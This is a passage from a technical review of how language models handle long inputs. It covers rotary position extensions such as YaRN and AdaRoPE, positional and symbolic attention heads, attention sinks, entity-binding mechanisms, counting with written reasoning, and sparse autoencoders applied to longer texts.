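Here γ is 0 when *r_i* is below 1, 1 when *r_i* is above 32, and (*r_i* − 1)/31 in between. Peng and colleagues found these thresholds by experiment on Llama models. In the 4,096-token example, the 21 fastest pairs keep their speed, the 18 that never completed a turn slow down by the full factor of 256, and the remaining 25 slow down by smaller factors.

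YaRN also sharpens attention, to counteract its thinning out over more tokens. It multiplies each query and each key by

0.1 ln(*s*) + 1

For *s* = 256, the formula gives a factor of 1.55. Queries and keys are both multiplied by this factor, so their scores rise by a factor of 1.55², or about 2.4. Peng and colleagues fitted the formula by minimizing perplexity in Llama models at various values of *s*. Their fine-tuned extensions stop at *s* = 32, so 256 is far outside the range they tested.

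At first it was unclear why sharpening attention helps. Zhang, Li and Liu (2024), in *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples*, measured the entropy of attention, which is high when a head spreads its weight over many tokens. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, entropy in all but the first two layers hardly rose when the number of tokens doubled from 1,024 to 2,048. They infer that these layers depend on attention staying about equally concentrated, and that sharpening helps restore this concentration on inputs longer than those in training.

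In YaRN's basic form, *s* depends on the longest input the developer plans for, and the same settings, including the sharpening, apply even to a prompt of 20 words. A lead of 10 in raw score would therefore become a lead of 24 on a short prompt, where the sharpening isn't needed. Dynamic scaling avoids this by setting *s* to the current length divided by the original length, and never below 1. Short prompts then run exactly as they did before the extension. However, this makes it harder to compare circuits across lengths, because the position encoding changes along with the input. The software also has to store keys before rotation, because a key rotated at one value of *s* will be wrong at the next.

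### Raising the base and training on long text

Many developers now choose a high base before or during training. Llama 3 uses 500,000, which stretches the wavelength of the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions to about 2.6 million tokens. Over a million-token input, that pair completes only 0.4 of a turn.

A model with a higher base still needs long training texts. In 8,192 tokens, 29 of the 64 pairs don't complete a turn with a base of 500,000, compared with 14 at a base of 10,000. The slowest pair covers 0.3% of a turn in training but about 40% over a million tokens, so nearly all of those angles are new to the model. Training on longer texts includes more of those angles. In *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a model with a raised base on the same number of tokens, using texts of 4,000 tokens for one and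 32,000 for the other. The version trained on longer texts had clearly lower attention entropy on long inputs and found more needles.

Lowering the base instead lets every pair complete a turn in training, so that no angle is ever new. But according to *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024), each context length requires a minimum base, and a model below that minimum can keep a misleadingly low perplexity while losing the ability to retrieve distant information. Wertheimer and colleagues saw something similar when they sped up all the pairs in their small model. It scored 16.0 on RULER at its training length, compared with 39.7 at the ordinary speeds.

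Extending a model to longer inputs can take little fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens with 600 training steps on texts of 64,000 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version then found a five-digit passkey 99.4% of the time at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, twice the length of its fine-tuning texts. Zhang, Li and Liu reached 16,384 tokens with six training steps and 100 long conversations, using a higher base and their own version of the sharpening. LongRoPE, by Ding and colleagues, searches for a separate factor for each pair and goes beyond 2 million tokens, but it needs several rounds of fine-tuning.

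### Positional and symbolic heads

The effect of changing rotation speeds on a head depends on which pairs the head uses. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define two extremes in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head acts positionally if shuffling the earlier tokens' keys leaves the score at each position unchanged, as in a head that always attends to the previous token. A head acts symbolically if each key keeps its score when it moves to another position, as in a head that looks for a particular name. They prove that a head can do both on the same input only if it attends evenly to every token.

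To measure this in real models, they wrote prompts with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", swapped blocks of text, and checked whether attention stayed in place (positional behaviour) or moved with the words (symbolic behaviour). Across models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3 families, symbolic behaviour was associated with slowly rotating pairs and positional behaviour with moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs tended to score high on both measures, which indicates nearly even attention.

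Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, had found much the same division in Gemma 7B. Most of its heads rely on slow pairs, while a few in the first and last layers use the fastest ones to attend to the current token or the one before it. The two studies disagree somewhat about the very fastest pairs, where Barbero and colleagues find sharp positional heads and prove that such heads can be arbitrarily sharp.

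The induction circuit needs both positional and symbolic behaviour. A positional head marks each token with its predecessor, and a symbolic head finds the matching mark. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back, including the previous-token head. In these heads, the query direction is nearly the same for every token, and so is the key direction, so distance alone determines where they attend, even on random text. The rotary pairs that rotate at fast and medium speeds create the attention peak at that distance, and the slow pairs contribute little.

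*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) provides evidence from the weights of the matching head. It splits the matrix that produces a head's scores into a part that ignores distance and a part that varies with it. The ratio of their squared sizes, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, measures how much rotation can affect the head. Induction heads have low ratios. In four models, the ratio's correlation with scores on an induction test ranged from −0.55 to −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads were always among the 30% of heads with the lowest ratios.

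Bento's result partly addresses the concern that a test with a single repeated string can't show whether a head is matching content or counting steps. The strongest induction heads can't depend much on distance, at least over the distances that were averaged, which extend only to the model's context length.

YaRN should therefore leave the induction circuit mostly intact. The matching head hardly uses rotation, and the previous-token head can rely on fast pairs that YaRN doesn't change. The pairs that YaRN slows down barely matter at a distance of one token, since even the fastest of them turns less than three degrees per token. YaRN is more likely to disrupt heads that attend much further back. Cheng and colleagues found heads in Qwen2.5-7B with fixed offsets of more than 500 tokens. Over 500 tokens, pair 32 in the earlier example turns 5 radians, and YaRN with *s* = 256 cuts this to 0.9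 radians. A head that used this pair to find a token 500 places back would have to learn to use the smaller angle.

Symbolic heads have a different problem, because even the slow pairs eventually rotate too far. Suppose a query and a matching key line up exactly in the slowest pair at short distances. With a base of 10,000, the pair contributes nothing to the match when the tokens are 13,600 positions apart, and it counts fully against the match at 27,200. Barbero and colleagues prove that such a channel can't stay reliable as the context grows, and argue that this is why a higher base helps. With a base of 500,000, the pair contributes to the match until the tokens are about 640,000 positions apart, which is still short of a million.

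### Does extension change attention on short prompts?

If extending a model changed its heads even on short inputs, a circuit found in the original model would be a poor guide to the extended one at any length. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with the three methods and compared average attention at 2,048 tokens with the original model's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.05 for YaRN and 0.06 for NTK-aware scaling, but 1.29 for position interpolation. They conclude that YaRN and NTK-aware scaling don't affect attention patterns within the original length.

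This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about individual heads, because changes in different heads can cancel out in an average. The scale is also puzzling, because Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions normally can't exceed 1, so it is safer to treat these numbers as a ranking than as absolute sizes.

Bento reports the opposite result for perplexity. Applying YaRN with *s* = 4 to all the heads of Mistral-7B raised its perplexity from 7.63 to 19.37 on 512-token inputs and from 5.44 to 162.96 at 4,096 tokens, which is still inside the model's original window.

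The obvious explanation is that Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned their models and Bento, who mentions no fine-tuning, apparently did not. Two other studies allow a check because they tested YaRN both with and without further training. Peng and colleagues ran one, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the other, *AdaRoPE*, which extended two models from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

| Model and test | *s* | Original | YaRN, no training | YaRN, after training |
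|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, perplexity at 2,048 tokens | 4 | 4.05 | 4.19 | – |
| LLaMA-7B, perplexity at 2,048 tokens | 16 | 4.05 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-3-8B, RULER score at 8,000 tokens | 8 | 82.4 | 75.8 | 83.3 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B, RULER score at 8,000 tokens | 8 | 48.5 | 24.7 | 33.8 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity at 512 tokens | 4 | 7.63 | 19.37 | – |

Fine-tuning removed most of the damage in LLaMA-7B and all of it in Llama-3-8B. But a lack of fine-tuning can't explain Bento's result, because LLaMA-7B's perplexity rose by only 3% at the same stretch without fine-tuning, while Mistral-7B's rose by 154%. Even plain position interpolation did less harm, raising LLaMA-7B's perplexity to 7.09. Some feature of Mistral-7B or of Bento's implementation is a more likely cause, and running Bento's code on LLaMA-7B would show which.

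Bento also applied YaRN to only the half of the heads that rotation can affect most, and perplexity at 512 tokens rose to 12.92 instead of 19.37. The other heads may be better left alone, or changing half as many heads may simply do less damage. Applying YaRN to a random half would settle this.

SmolLM's result is a better reason for caution. YaRN halved SmolLM's RULER score at a length the model could already handle, and training recovered only part of the loss. Without training, its average on ordinary short-text benchmarks fell only from 64.9 to 62.6. So an extended model can score almost as well as before on short tests even when its retrieval has become much worse. It seems reasonable to expect heads found before extension to behave similarly on short prompts afterwards in a model like Llama-3-8B, provided the developers trained it well, but a researcher should test the heads again in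 a small model.

### When queries and keys drift together

These methods are based on the premise that unfamiliar angles are the problem, which leaves open how the angles affect attention. Wertheimer and colleagues propose an explanation involving the attention sink. They plotted the queries and keys of Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia text and found that, within each head, the keys form one tight cluster and the queries form another on roughly the opposite side of the origin. Most scores are therefore negative. The first token's key is short, so its score is close to zero, which is higher than most of the others. As a result, the sink gets most of the attention unless another key matches the query unusually well.

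Rotation loosens the clusters, but within the training length of 8,192 tokens the effect is modest, and the model has adapted to it during training. Beyond that length, more pairs rotate far from their starting positions, and the clusters spread out until they overlap. By 65,536 tokens, the clusters are no longer separate in the head that Wertheimer and colleagues show. Some unrelated keys happen to line up with a query and get high positive scores, and the sink's share of attention falls towards zero.

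Adding tokens to the softmax would also shrink the sink's share of attention, so Wertheimer and colleagues recomputed attention from the same model's queries and keys without the rotation. The sink's share then stayed roughly constant over the same lengths, even though the number of keys grew just as much. Most of the collapse in this model must therefore come from rotation.

They also say that losing the sink is the reason the model breaks on long inputs. This is plausible, since removing the first tokens from memory also breaks many models, but overlapping clusters would do harm even if the sink remained, by sending attention to the wrong tokens. Raising the sink's score by hand at 65,536 tokens would help separate the two effects. If that restored the model's predictions, losing the sink would be the main problem.

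Position interpolation and YaRN both limit the drift, because they keep the slow pairs within the range of angles from training. Wertheimer and colleagues also designed an encoding, RoPE-ID, that keeps the clusters apart by construction. It rotates half the coordinates fast enough to complete at least two turns in training and leaves the other half unrotated. They trained billion-parameter models on 4,096 tokens and tested them on RULER with no further training:

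| Position encoding | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary RoPE on half the coordinates | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Fast rotation on all coordinates | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 |
| RoPE-ID with sharpening | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 |
| Ordinary RoPE, extended with YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 |

Neither change works alone, as their account predicts. Leaving half the coordinates unrotated keeps the clusters partly separate but doesn't stop the slow pairs from reaching new angles. Rotating all the coordinates quickly removes the new angles but lets the clusters merge completely. The last three rows also show that new angles are only part of the difficulty, because sharpening attention more than doubled RoPE-ID's score at 16,000 tokens. Attention must have been spread too thinly even though every angle was familiar.

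### Reversed preferences and blurred positions

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) describes two ways rotation can fail even if every angle occurred in training. In semantic reversal, a change in distance alone makes the wrong key score higher than the right one. For the query "country", "France" might score higher than "chair" when both are nearby but lower when both are further away. In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token changes its score so little that the head can't distinguish adjacent positions.

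Reducing one of these failures tends to increase the other. Suppose the slow pairs give "France" a steady lead of 2, and the fastest pair adds a term that swings between −3 and 3 as the distance changes. "France" then falls behind at about 27% of distances, and moving the keys by one token can change the lead by up to 2.88. If the term swings only between −1 and 1, "France" never falls behind, but moving the keys by one token changes the lead by at most 0.96. Longer contexts make the conflict worse because pairs that barely change over a short text swing back and forth over a long one.

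Wu, Du and Peng prove that, for a given comparison between two keys and a given tolerance for each failure, there is a length beyond which the head can't avoid both failures. The theorem holds only under certain conditions on the tolerances and the range of lengths. It doesn't give a maximum context length for a model, because it concerns a single score comparison in one head, and a model has many heads that can divide the work.

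They then measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings. They kept the queries and keys from the models' ordinary runs fixed and recomputed the scores at other distances. Reasoning tasks ranked higher for semantic reversal, and tasks that require picking one of several similar keys ranked higher for positional insensitivity. These rankings only compare the tasks with one another, so they don't show how often either failure causes a wrong answer. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.66. They differed most on tasks that require finding the item next to a given one, which ranked among the three most prone to reversal for Qwen3-8B and between 34th and 38th for Llama.

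Wu, Du and Peng also weakened or strengthened the fast pairs in selected heads, using these rankings to choose the direction for each task. The largest gains were 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama. Gains on new data would probably be smaller, because they tried several strengths for each task and reported the best one on the same examples. In roughly a third of the settings, even the best strength brought no improvement. Still, the large gains suggest that the rotation speeds were limiting some heads that could otherwise do the task.

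### Different settings for different heads

YaRN gives every head the same rotation speeds and sharpening, which Wang and colleagues argue can't suit all heads. They estimated how many tokens a head effectively attends to, a number that equals 1 if all the attention weight is on one token and the full input length if the weight is spread evenly. In Llama-3-8B, one head in the first layer attends to a few hundred tokens, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the input length. A head near the end of the model attends to only one or two tokens at every length. Sharpening suits a head that must pick out a single token from a longer input, but it could harm a head that averages over the whole text.

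They also say that stretching makes previous-token heads shift their attention towards tokens further back. This is true of position interpolation, as the arithmetic above shows. The shift should be much smaller with YaRN, because it leaves the speed of the fastest-rotating pairs unchanged.

Their method, AdaRoPE, learns separate rotation speeds and sharpening for each head (heads that share keys also share speeds). In the most informative experiment, they froze all of the model's other weights and trained only these settings, on 100 texts from a collection of books. The RULER scores for Llama-3-8B were:

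| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN, no training | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| AdaRoPE, only its own settings trained | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |
| YaRN, then further training of the model | 83.3 | 80.2 | 73.8 | 61.6 |
| AdaRoPE, then further training of both | 84.0 | 82.9 | 76.0 | 69.1 |

AdaRoPE used 100 training texts and plain YaRN used none, so the first two rows don't isolate the benefit of treating heads separately. Wang and colleagues isolated it in a test on SmolLM. When they trained the rotation speeds but made all heads share them, the score at 64,000 tokens was 10.7, about the same as YaRN's 11.5. When each head had its own speeds, the score was 15.8.

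The increase from 12.8 to 51.9 is the most useful result here for interpretability. The weights that produce the model's queries, keys and values were the same in both cases, so a model trained on 8,000-token inputs already had the components needed for much of the retrieval at 64,000 tokens. These components mostly failed with YaRN's settings, but better rotation speeds and sharpening were enough to make them work. A researcher running an ablation study on the YaRN version at 64,000 tokens could easily have concluded that the original retrieval heads don't work at that length.

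Further training of the model added another 17 points, so better settings for the heads did not provide all of the possible improvement. The extension to 64,000 tokens was also only eightfold. Extending the same model to a million would require a factor of 128, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether settings learned from so few texts would work at that length.

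## Entity binding and counting when the input holds many items

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to connect pie to Ann. Researchers call this entity binding. The pairing exists only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned it in training and must record it in its activations as it reads. A ledger or a contract may contain hundreds of such pairings. Most early experiments used two or three, and the explanation they produced turned out to be incomplete.

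### Binding by order in the list

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds one tag to the vectors for Alice and France and a different tag to those for Bob and Thailand, then answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country with his tag.

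To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags and used it to swap the tags on the two countries. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model placed Alice in Thailand. When they also swapped the tags on the people, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect.

The tags seem to encode each item's place in the list (first, second and so on), not its distance in tokens. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traces binding to a few directions in the activations that mainly represent this order. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position numbers in the rotary encoding, the model's answers hardly changed.

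Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, give the clearest demonstration. In one story, the first character pours beer and the second pours coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. When they copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first, in the middle layers of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector must have encoded something like "the first drink". In later layers the same operation produced "tea", because the model had already looked up the drink.

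### Three ways to find the answer

In a list of two pairs, every pair is either first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, went up to 20 groups of items, and found that order alone no longer explained the answers. They distinguish three mechanisms:

- Positional: the model works out that the question concerns, say, the second clause, and takes the answer from the second clause.
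- Lexical: it finds the clause that contains the word in the question, and takes the answer from there.
- Reflexive: it follows a stored pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

The reflexive mechanism is needed because attention only runs backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the model hasn't read "tea" when it computes the vector for "Tim", so a search for tea can't find a match there. But the vector for "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve to answer "Who loves tea?"

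On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and the second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the last token's vector from the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

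| What the copied vector means | Mechanism | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "the second clause" | positional | jam |
| "the clause with Ann" | lexical | ale |
| "the word pie" | reflexive | pie |
| nothing the model uses | none | tea |

The third row is ambiguous because "pie" is also the right answer to the second prompt, and the vector might contain the word itself. So they replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod" until they copied the vector one layer later. So before that layer, the vector holds a pointer, which can't retrieve the word if it is missing from the first prompt.

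The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the other models showed the same pattern. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism contributed most when the answer was the first. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one that the positional mechanism indicated, as if the vector encoded only an approximate position.

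The experiment makes the mechanisms point to different answers, so the result doesn't mean that models get the middle of a list wrong 80% of the time. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same answer, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that answer.

### How much of the old account survives

To see whether the three mechanisms are enough, they built a formula that predicts the model's preference for each group *i*:

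score of group *i* = *w*_pos × (bell curve centred on *i_P*) + *w*_lex[*i_L*] (only if *i* = *i_L*) + *w*_ref[*i_R*] (only if *i* = *i_R*)

Here *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The width of the bell curve varies along the list, and the weights of the other two terms depend on the groups they indicate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to the results of 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R*. They scored how closely the predicted probabilities matched the language model's, with 1 meaning identical. The scores below are averages over questions about the first, second and third item in a group, on a task about musicians and their instruments.

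| Account | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Positional only, exact position | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The paper emphasises that the older account, in the second row, does worse than a uniform guess. That is true for Gemma, but the comparison is harsh because the account puts all its probability on one group, so it scores very badly whenever the model answers with a neighbouring one. Spreading that probability over nearby positions, with no other mechanism added, raises the score to 0.76 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen. Order therefore still explains a lot, but the older account overstated how precise the order is and left out two mechanisms.

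Separate work supports the division between order and wording. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, examined the queries and keys of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on lists of nine pairs. One set of directions encoded an item's order and another encoded which word it was. Swapping either part between two items moved some of the attention from the correct item to the other, and swapping both moved most of it.

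They also found that order usually takes up just two or three dimensions, apparently regardless of how many items the list contains. That may be why positions in the middle are hard to distinguish. If 20 items occupy the same space as three, neighbours end up close together, and Feng and Steinhardt had already found that models have trouble telling close tags apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the same crowding when they trained probes to read an item's place in the list. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew as the list got longer.

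### More items or more tokens?

A list of 20 groups is also longer than a list of three, so either the number of groups or the length of the text could explain the difference in results. In an appendix, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with neutral sentences until each was as long as the list of 20. The results were much like those for unpadded lists with the same number of groups, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens, at least over this range. But 20 short clauses come to a few hundred tokens at most, so the experiment provides little evidence about long inputs.

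A second experiment inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time and 10,000 in total, and repeated the interventions on Gemma-2-2B. The balance of the mechanisms barely changed when the text became ten times longer. With more padding, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional answers and near misses became slightly more common. The positional signal also grew more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens, it had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group, but was still fairly strong in the second half.

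Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models get "lost in the middle", because the precise mechanism fades and the model has to depend on an imprecise one. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Gemma 2 is poorly suited to testing it. The longest inputs exceeded its 8,192-token context window. Half of its layers also attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, so they can't reach most of the first half of a 10,000-token list. Either limit could produce the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B has neither problem at this length, so running the padding experiment on it would show whether the lexical mechanism still weakens.

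Unrelated filler may reduce recall more when the input holds more pairs. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) varied the number of pairs and the amount of filler separately, placing the filler between the list and the question. With one pair and 256 tokens of filler, a typical small model lost about 14% of its recall, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost only 1.6%. This fits Liu's finding that neutral filler hardly affects the lookup of one fact. With eight pairs, the same amount of filler cut median recall from 54% to 20% in a partly different group of models.

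Their errors don't fully fit the three-mechanism account. A pair's position in the list predicted mistakes, but accuracy was highest for the first pairs and did not recover for the last ones. When a model was wrong, it named a neighbouring item no more often than chance would predict. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that the block of filler before the question might explain the missing recovery. The models were also small, and many were old. Pythia models lost half of their recall at somewhere between three and six pairs, whether they had 410 million parameters or 12 billion.

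### An old mechanism that short prompts hid

The evidence suggests that long lists expose an existing mechanism rather than create a new one. The model's weights are the same for a list of three items as for a list of 20. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every length in between, the positional mechanism gradually became less reliable for items in the middle, and no other mechanism suddenly appeared at any length. The lexical mechanism also closely resembles the induction head, which researchers had already found on very short prompts.

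Two-pair prompts couldn't have revealed the mixture of mechanisms. They have only two possible answers, too few to tell three mechanisms apart, and they have no middle positions, where the positional mechanism fails. The experiments on short lists were sound, and models do use order, but the assumption that no other mechanism was necessary was wrong.

The order code carries over to somewhat richer text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, generated passages of several sentences in which each person or object has several properties, such as a city of birth and a city of residence. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors for the properties formed a grid, with the order of the entities along one axis and the order of the relations along the other. Moving a vector to another cell changed the answer accordingly. Dai and colleagues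 deliberately phrased their questions so that the model couldn't match them to the wording of the passage. Their results therefore show that the order code exists in longer passages, but not how much a model relies on it when questions aren't phrased this way.

The mixture may also depend on the prompt and the model. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar positional blur in Gemma models when a story removes objects from boxes, but little or none when the prompt includes two worked examples. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes a binding task that newer frontier models can do but the models it examined internally could not, and suggests that the newer models may bind in more sophisticated ways. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested at most 20 groups. A million-token ledger could hold tens of thousands, and nobody in this line of work has checked how models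 bind that many.

### Counting records in a long text

To count the items in a text correctly, a model has to find every one. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered one-sentence records of cities' audit scores through a long run of essays and asked models how many records there were. They compared models that had to answer at once with models that could reason in writing first, usually two modes of the same model.

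Even on short texts, direct answers became less accurate as the number of records grew. At 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across 12 models was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with 20. Written reasoning raised each model's accuracy, averaged over texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, by 28 to 63 percentage points.

Shan and colleagues examined how Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B count records in texts of about 10,000 tokens. When the model answers directly, a group of attention heads spreads its attention over all the records at once. Switching off 32 of these heads in Qwen changed its count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4% for random heads. The last token of each record also carries a noisy running count. In texts with ten records, a simple classifier using Qwen's vector for that token correctly identified which record it was only 46% of the time, compared with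 10% for guessing.

When the model reasons first, it lists the records one by one, and before each entry some heads attend mainly to the next record in the text. The same kind of classifier, applied to the vectors at the end of each list entry, was right 98% of the time. This comparison makes reasoning look somewhat better than it is, because it includes only complete and correct lists, and the entries were numbered.

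Shan and colleagues therefore ran an intervention on unnumbered lists. They replaced, for example, the fifth entry's vectors with the sixth's. If the vectors track progress through the list, the model should then skip a record and continue with the seventh. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, and they nearly always continued correctly from there. However, the vectors also contain the city's name, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't show whether the model finds the next record by its position in the list or by the name of the preceding city.

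Once the model has written the list, it no longer needs the original text. Erasing the records from Qwen's memory left its accuracy at 97%, while erasing the list reduced accuracy to 1%. Reasoning replaces one lookup of many scattered items with a series of single lookups, followed by a count over a short list.

Each lookup can still fail. If a fraction γ of them fail independently, the chance of a correct count of *N* records is

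(1 − γ)^*N*

With γ at 2%, the model counts five records correctly 90% of the time and 20 records 67% of the time. If a longer text raises γ to 4%, these rates fall to 82% and 44%. A loss of reliability in the retrieval heads that is too small to notice on a needle test could therefore make counts much less accurate.

Accuracy fell on longer texts when Shan and colleagues tested two larger models at up to 100,000 tokens. With reasoning, both models scored at least 98% on texts of up to 20,000 tokens. Between 25,000 and 100,000 tokens, the reported averages imply that Gemma-4-31B scored about 78% with reasoning and Qwen3-32B about 50%. They imply scores of about 26% and 13% when the models answered directly.

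Shan and colleagues fitted several curves to accuracy at up to 20,000 tokens, but the curves predicted accuracy at longer lengths poorly. Even one of the best, in which γ rises in proportion to length, was typically off by 18 points for Gemma and 44 for Qwen. Factors other than retrieval may also have contributed. Qwen was running well beyond its original window of 32,768 tokens without YaRN, and the output limit of 4,096 tokens cut off some of the reasoning. With one record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen failed in 16 of 30 trials, and in 12 of those it reached the output limit, usually while repeating itself.

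### A countdown that many tasks share

In the binding results, the explanation from short prompts missed part of the mechanism. But a mechanism found in one narrow task can also turn out to serve many. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) began with requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'", which require Llama-3.1-70B to track how many words are left.

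Three heads in layer 18 attend to the token "-word" in the request, where the model has stored the target length. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end, so their combined output rises as the sentence nears the target length. Their keys encode the target length and their queries encode the current position. For two of the three heads, the query and key match best when the position and target length are about equal.

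The target length doesn't have to be explicit. After two random strings of 12 characters, the model predicts that a third will be about as long. Dunefsky and colleagues found this length encoded at the mark that closes each earlier string. When they replaced the vectors there with ones from shorter strings, the model predicted a correspondingly shorter third string. The keys for these implied lengths resembled the keys for explicit lengths.

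A search of ordinary text found that the heads' output also signalled an approaching end in DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, the cells of text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. The geometry of the keys and queries matches one that earlier researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it helps determine when the model breaks a line.

These examples are less certain than the first two tasks, because Dunefsky and colleagues chose them by hand and didn't intervene on the heads in them. They also show reuse across tasks but don't show reuse across input lengths. The search used passages of 368 tokens and whole chat conversations. The countdown is already imprecise at modest targets. Llama's sentences were almost always the right length for targets of up to ten words, but typically missed a target of 24 words by nearly four. Long inputs add a separate difficulty, because the heads have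 to find the "-word" token again at every step. Placing the request 100,000 tokens before the sentence would test whether they can still find it.

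## Features, linear directions and probes on long inputs

Suppose a researcher has trained an SAE on short texts, found a feature that is active on legal language, and wants to use it on a million-token case file. This requires three things. The SAE must still reconstruct the model's activations, or its features will miss part of what the model represents. The feature's direction must still represent legal language. And if a classifier combines a million readings into a single yes or no, its method must work for a million readings as well as for a hundred. Each condition needs its own evidence, because a classifier can fail on activations that the SAE reconstructs accurately.

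### Reconstructing activations from longer texts

An SAE describes one token's activation at a time. Its encoder gives each of the *m* features a strength, usually zero, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion:

reconstruction = *b* + *f*_1 *d*_1 + *f*_2 *d*_2 + … + *f*_*m* *d*_*m*

Here *f*_*i* is the strength of feature *i*, *d*_*i* is its direction, and *b* is a constant vector. In Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, each activation has 4,096 coordinates. Each dictionary has roughly 33,000 or 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active at a time.

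The SAE formula doesn't depend on the length of the text, but a token's activation depends on everything before it, so an SAE trained on short texts learns only from the activations that short texts produce. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a context length of 64 tokens for all its experiments, including those with OpenAI's largest SAE of 2024, which had 16 million features and described activations from GPT-4. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) cut each document to 1,024 tokens for its collection of SAEs.

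They then tested these SAEs on 166 documents from a collection of long texts, each cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The number can rise because, after training, He and colleagues kept every feature above a fixed threshold, chosen to let through 50 on average, instead of always keeping the 50 strongest.

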